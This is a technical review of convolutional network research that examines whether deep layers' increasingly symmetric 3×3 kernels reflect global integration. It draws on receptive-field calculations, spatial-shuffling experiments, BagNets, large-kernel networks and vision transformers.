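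They also restricted the depthwise kernels of two MobileNets, small networks designed for phones, to their four-way mixture, one additional layer at a time. Accuracy changed little at any stage, so no single layer appeared to need unrestricted kernels. But the 1×1 convolutions, which hold nearly all of a MobileNet's weights, could still adapt.

### Removing spatial order from the deep layers

Nobody seems to have imposed square symmetry on only the deep layers of a large classifier. In the closest experiment, Fan, Xian and colleagues (*Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, 2020) scrambled the positions in the feature maps before each of the last few convolutions. They shuffled each channel separately and drew a new random order each time the network ran, in training and in testing.

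After shuffling, any value in a channel is equally likely to lie under any weight of the kernel. Away from the borders, the kernel's average output is

(w_1 + w_2 + … + w_9) × (average of the channel)

Only the sum of the weights affects this average. The gradients and the other zero-sum patterns add only random variation, so they don't help the network in the shuffled layers.

In VGG16 on CIFAR-100, shuffling the last four of the 13 convolutional layers barely changed accuracy, from 74.10% to 74.07%. Shuffling the last seven lowered it to 71.44%, and the last ten to 57.05%. The deep layers evidently need much less spatial information than the early ones.

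Small images are part of the explanation. CIFAR-100 images are 32 pixels wide, and a standard VGG16 shrinks them to 2×2 by its last three convolutional layers, which leaves little to shuffle. However, Fan and colleagues report a similar pattern with ResNet50 and ResNet152, and on ImageNet, so image size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Shuffling the spatial order in the last four layers of a VGG16 trained in the usual way reduced its accuracy from 74.10% to 23.49%. That network had come to rely on spatial order in those layers, even though a network trained without it reached 74.07%. Spatial order is therefore unnecessary there, but the 74.07% result reveals little about how an ordinary VGG16 uses its deep kernels.

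This tolerance also makes a simple test of deep symmetry hard to interpret. If imposing square symmetry on the last few layers did not reduce accuracy, those layers might simply work with almost any kernels. A better test would impose square symmetry on the deep layers of one network and sign-reversing kernels on the same layers of another, then repeat both in the early layers. If the trend reflects what each depth needs, symmetric kernels should give higher accuracy in the deep layers and sign-reversing ones in the early layers. Finding out which part of its kernels an ordinary network uses would take a different experiment, such as deleting the symmetric or antisymmetric part one layer at a time and measuring accuracy before any retraining.

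## Whether symmetric kernels amount to global integration

Calling the trend a move to global integration could mean that symmetric kernels widen the region of the image that a unit responds to, or that they add up evidence from a region without recording where in it the evidence lies. There is little support for the first reading. Adding up evidence is a more plausible role for the deep layers of a classifier, but other parts of the network can do that too.

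### The receptive field of VGG16

A symmetric 3×3 kernel covers nine positions in its input map, and so does an oriented one. How much of the image those positions cover depends on the earlier layers. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (2025) gives the general formula for the width of the receptive field:

r = 1 + Σ_i (k_i − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_{i−1}

Here k_i is the kernel size of layer i and s_i its stride. A 2×2 pooling step counts as a layer with k = 2 and s = 2. In VGG16, the first two convolutions give fields of 3 and 5 pixels. Pooling adds one more pixel and doubles the distance between neighbouring positions, so the third convolution adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels and brings the field to 10. The rest follow in the same way:

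| Convolutions | Distance between positions (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 3, 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 10, 14 |
| 5 to 7 | 4 | 24, 32, 40 |
| 8 to 10 | 8 | 60, 76, 92 |
| 11 to 13 | 16 | 132, 164, 196 |

Without pooling, the last layer's receptive field would be only 27 pixels wide. Because of pooling, a Prewitt kernel in that layer compares places 32 pixels apart in the image, which is hardly local, while a blur in the first layer averages over 3 pixels.

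### The effective receptive field

Usually, only some of the pixels in a unit's receptive field noticeably affect its output. The area they occupy is called the effective receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured it in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* by calculating how much a unit's output changes when each input pixel changes slightly.

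Pixels near the centre have more influence because more routes lead from them to the unit. With one-dimensional kernels of (1, 1, 1), these are the numbers of routes from each pixel:

```
1 layer            1  1  1
2 layers        1  2  3  2  1
3 layers     1  3  6  7  6  3  1
```

As layers accumulate, the numbers approach a Gaussian curve. For n layers of k×k averaging, its standard deviation is

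σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

The effective field therefore grows with the square root of depth. Because the full field grows in proportion to depth, the effective field covers a smaller share of it in deeper networks. In simulations, Luo and colleagues found that the effective field's size grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

They derived the same growth for networks with random weights. A pixel's influence is then as likely to be negative as positive, but its variance spreads exactly as it would if every kernel took an average. Random 3×3 kernels have two-thirds of their energy in the antisymmetric part, so this Gaussian spreading doesn't require symmetric kernels.

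Training enlarged the effective field in both networks tested. In a ResNet that labels street scenes, its diameter grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels, out of a theoretical field of 505. In another trained on CIFAR-10, it also grew significantly but still didn't fill the 32-pixel image, although the theoretical field was 74 pixels wide. Frija-Altarac and Toews overstate this result when they say that the effective field typically grows to match the theoretical one. In the street-scene network, it reached only about 30% of the theoretical width.

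Later measurements also cast doubt on the square-root rule for trained networks. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, fitted a Gaussian to the effective fields of ResNets trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average of its horizontal and vertical standard deviations:

| Network | Full field (pixels) | Standard deviation of effective field (pixels) |
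|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 75 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 64 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 60 |

From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the full field more than triples while the effective field stays about the same size. ResNet-34 has a much larger effective field on images of the same size, so the 224-pixel input probably isn't the limit. Adding layers evidently doesn't guarantee broader integration, regardless of the kernels' shape.

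### Spreading and moving

Repeated averaging spreads a pattern much more slowly than a gradient kernel with ReLU can move it. Over 13 layers without pooling, 3×3 averaging gives a standard deviation of √(13 × 8/12) ≈ 2.9 pixels, while translation at one pixel per layer covers 13 pixels.

Pooling increases both distances but doesn't change which is larger. If every pooling step in VGG16 were an average, repeated averaging would give a standard deviation of about 26 pixels at the last convolution, while moving one position at every convolution would cover 90 pixels.

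Frija-Altarac and Toews therefore suggest that the antisymmetric part of the kernels explains why the effective field grows during training. If so, the trend toward symmetry would be evidence against interpreting symmetric kernels as global integration, because deeper layers would have less of the component that carries information furthest. In the thesis, Frija-Altarac proposes more specifically that the alignment of gradients between layers lets signals travel, but leaves testing this to future work.

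The difference in speed is real, but moving a signal is not the same as gathering signals from a wider area. These are the effects of repeating some simple kernels 13 times without pooling:

| Kernel | β² | Distance moved (pixels) | Standard deviation (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the central pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian blur, from (1, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average of all nine positions | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
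| Average of the four corners | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| One-pixel shift | 0.75 | 13 | 0 |

A unit at the end of 13 shifts responds to only one distant pixel. Its receptive field widens only if different channels carry signals in different directions and the network then combines them.

The signals also have to keep moving in the same direction. If each layer moves them one pixel left or right at random, the standard deviation of their displacement after 13 layers is √13 ≈ 3.6 pixels, only slightly more than averaging gives. The alignment that Frija-Altarac found in VGG16 doesn't show whether signals keep their direction, because the method identifies the line along which each filter is oriented but not which way the filter points along it. A signal could therefore continue or turn back at the next layer.

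The table also shows that β² is a poor measure of breadth. The first four kernels are all perfectly symmetric, but their spread ranges from zero to the maximum for a 3×3 kernel with positive weights. Luo and colleagues identified the four-corner pattern as the widest and tried initializing a CIFAR-10 network with a milder version of it. This sped up training by 30% in a few runs, but the benefit was not consistent.

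Both trained networks in that study were ResNets, and Luo and colleagues found that shortcuts make the effective field smaller because they carry values forward without spreading them. The field could therefore also grow if training strengthens the convolutions relative to the shortcuts, without any change in kernel symmetry.

One could test both explanations by removing the antisymmetric part of the kernels in a trained VGG16, which has no shortcuts, and measuring its effective receptive field again. For comparison, one could remove the symmetric part instead. Such large changes would alter which values ReLU sets to zero, so it would be best to make them one layer at a time.

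### Knowing what without knowing where

The best argument for the integration reading rests on tolerance to small shifts in position rather than on distance. To recognise a dog, a classifier may need to know that an ear and a snout are present but not exactly where they are. A kernel dominated by its sum component helps because its output changes little when a feature moves by one position. A gradient kernel responds to differences between positions, which matter less once the features are informative.

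Global integration would explain symmetric kernels only if they contain a large sum component, since other symmetric kernels detect local contrast. Averaging in the deep layers is also less necessary in ResNet50, which averages its entire final map anyway. Blurring a map just before averaging it changes almost nothing except at the borders. Any benefit would have to come from blurring before ReLU, where adding up several weak responses could affect which ones stay above zero.

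Shuffling experiments provide some support for the idea that deep layers don't need positions. Fan and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-100 with the positions shuffled in up to seven of its last layers, and the network lost little accuracy.

They also tried averaging each map to a single value partway through the network and replacing all later convolutions with fully connected layers. On ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32 pixels, one VGG16 modified this way reached 46.05%, compared with 46.59% for the original.

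On full-sized ImageNet photographs, the evidence covers far fewer layers. Shuffling only VGG16's last convolutional layer, about 8% of the total, gave 73.51% accuracy, compared with 72.96% without shuffling. Fan and colleagues could modify only the last of ResNet50's 16 blocks without losing more than a percentage point of accuracy.

Image size may account for much of this difference. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) calls a layer unproductive if its input's receptive field is already at least as wide as the image. In earlier experiments, such layers did not make the categories easier to separate, and removing them did not reduce accuracy. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) proposed using only the receptive field and image size to predict, before training, which layers will be unproductive.

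In VGG16, the receptive field reaches 32 pixels at the sixth convolution. On a 32-pixel image, the rule therefore makes the last seven convolutions unproductive, the same seven that Fan and colleagues could shuffle with little loss in performance. On a 224-pixel image, the receptive field never reaches the full width, so none of the convolutions would count as unproductive. A deep layer may tolerate shuffling because it has no new context to gather, rather than because it specialises in gathering context.

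How much a network needs position also depends on its task. Fan and colleagues trained a network to find objects in photographs and draw boxes around them, then trained another with shuffling in the last layer of its ResNet50 section. Shuffling lowered the standard detection score from 50% to 34%. The share of predictions with the right category hardly changed (73.3% against 73.7%), but the share with the right category and a badly placed box doubled from 14.2% to 28.4%. The network therefore needed position to locate objects but could name them without it. If the symmetry trend reflects deeper layers relying less on position, it should be weaker in detection networks than in classifiers, which would be easy to check.

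*Towards Principled Design of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) advises against 1×1 kernels in early layers but prefers them in later ones. A 1×1 kernel is trivially symmetric, but it collects nothing from neighbouring positions. If a classifier works well with 1×1 kernels in place of 3×3 ones in its late layers, those layers can't depend heavily on averaging their neighbourhoods.

### Small patches and scrambled images

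A network can classify photographs fairly well without relating distant parts of the image. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNets, which replace most of the 3×3 kernels in ResNet50 with 1×1 kernels. This limits the receptive field at the top to a small patch. The network calculates the evidence for each category in every patch separately, then averages over all patches, so their arrangement does not affect the classification.

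With patches of 17×17 pixels, the network's five best guesses included the correct category for 80.5% of images, about the same as AlexNet. With 33×33 patches, they included it for 87.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9% by the same measure in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

BagNets integrate evidence globally, but only in the final average. Their performance shows that a fixed, symmetric average over the whole image after the last layer can be enough to turn local evidence into a good classification, without increasingly symmetric 3×3 kernels before it.

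Brendel and Bethge then tested whether ordinary networks work similarly. They blanked out separate patches of an image, one at a time and then all together. If the network simply adds up local evidence, the combined effect should equal the sum of the individual effects. In VGG16, the two were nearly equal for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, even though the last layer's receptive field is 196 pixels wide. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions between patches.

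VGG16 also still classified most images correctly after Brendel and Bethge scrambled their layout with a texture-generating algorithm, with accuracy falling only from 90.1% to 79.4%. That test favours VGG16 somewhat, because the algorithm preserves statistics taken from the network's own hidden layers. Still, both results suggest that VGG16 mostly adds up local evidence, the kind of integration that sum kernels could perform.

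ResNet50 seems to depend more on how the parts of an image are arranged, at least over moderate distances. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut images into square patches and shuffled them. With a 3×3 grid of patches about 75 pixels wide, a conventionally trained ResNet50 kept 83% of its original accuracy. With a 6×6 grid of patches about 37 pixels wide, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

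A BagNet can do well with patches of roughly that size, so the drop to 28% shows what ResNet50 learned to rely on rather than what the task requires. Shuffling also creates false edges where patches meet, and a 6×6 grid has more of them. A modern training recipe raised the figure for ResNet50 to 62%, and ConvNeXt V2 kept 65%. Training alone can therefore greatly change how much a network relies on local arrangement.

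Some tasks require a network to relate distant parts. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 patches, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores a point only if it recognises both. BagNets scored close to chance, as one would expect.

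Two vision transformers of the same size had similar ImageNet accuracies, 76.35% and 74.96%, but scored 23.61% and 77.78% respectively on the anagrams. The second had learned from images paired with text. High ImageNet accuracy therefore doesn't establish that a network integrates the arrangement of parts, and a β² trend in two ImageNet classifiers is even weaker evidence of it.

### Wide integration without symmetric small kernels

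Larger kernels widen the effective field much more efficiently than extra layers of small ones. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) compared trained ResNets with RepLKNet, which uses kernels up to 31×31. On images 1,024 pixels wide, half of the influence on a central unit in the last layer came from a square about 180 pixels wide in ResNet-101, 200 in ResNet-152 and 670 in RepLKNet.

Larger kernels in the last layers bring little benefit for classification. Enlarging the last-stage kernels of a MobileNet from 3×3 to 13×13 raised ImageNet accuracy only from 71.76% to 71.97%, while the score on a street-scene segmentation task rose from 72.31% to 74.62%. The ImageNet gain would probably be larger if classification depended heavily on the deep layers integrating over longer distances.

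Late spatial kernels do more than widen the area of the image that a network covers. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024) found that nine blocks with 13×13 kernels already covered enough of the image, and recommends 3×3 kernels for any further blocks. Removing those small kernels significantly reduced segmentation accuracy, although they may add little to the effective receptive field. The proposed explanation is that they build more abstract spatial patterns out of simpler ones.

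A network can also cover a wide area without square-symmetric kernels. *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023) replaced ConvNeXt's square kernels with long kernels that each span a single line of positions. Such a kernel cannot have square symmetry unless only its central weight is nonzero. The new network had a significantly wider effective receptive field than ConvNeXt, though the field was stretched horizontally and vertically. An extended version of the design had a roughly circular field.

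The shape of the receptive field may matter as well as its width. *UniConvNet* (Wang and Xi, 2025) argues that very large kernels disturb the smooth decline in influence from the centre outwards. It combines 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11 kernels to widen the field while keeping this decline. The network reached 84.2% on ImageNet, compared with 82.5% and 83.2% for two large-kernel networks of similar size. The networks differ in other ways, so the improvement may not come from the shape of the field.

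Vision transformers can combine distant parts of an image from the first layer, because attention is not limited to neighbouring positions. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reports that some attention heads, the parallel units that decide which positions to combine, already cover most of the image in the lowest layers, while others stay local. The average distance between the combined positions grows with depth. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found the same mix of local and global heads. It also found that the effective fields of transformers become much more global midway through the network, whereas those of ResNets grow gradually.

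Transformers can show a local-to-global trend even though they have no 3×3 kernels that could become more symmetric. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), the effective receptive fields of trained transformers grew from layer to layer, while those of untrained ones hardly did. This growth came from training, whereas in VGG16 the architecture alone determines how the full receptive field grows.

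Doshi and colleagues also tested where in a transformer long-range integration matters. They used DINOv2, which had learned from images without labels and scored 61.11% on the anagrams. They restricted attention in one part of the network at a time. Limiting each patch to neighbours at most one or two patches away hurt performance most in the middle layers and less in the late ones. Blocking those neighbours and leaving only the more distant patches made little difference.
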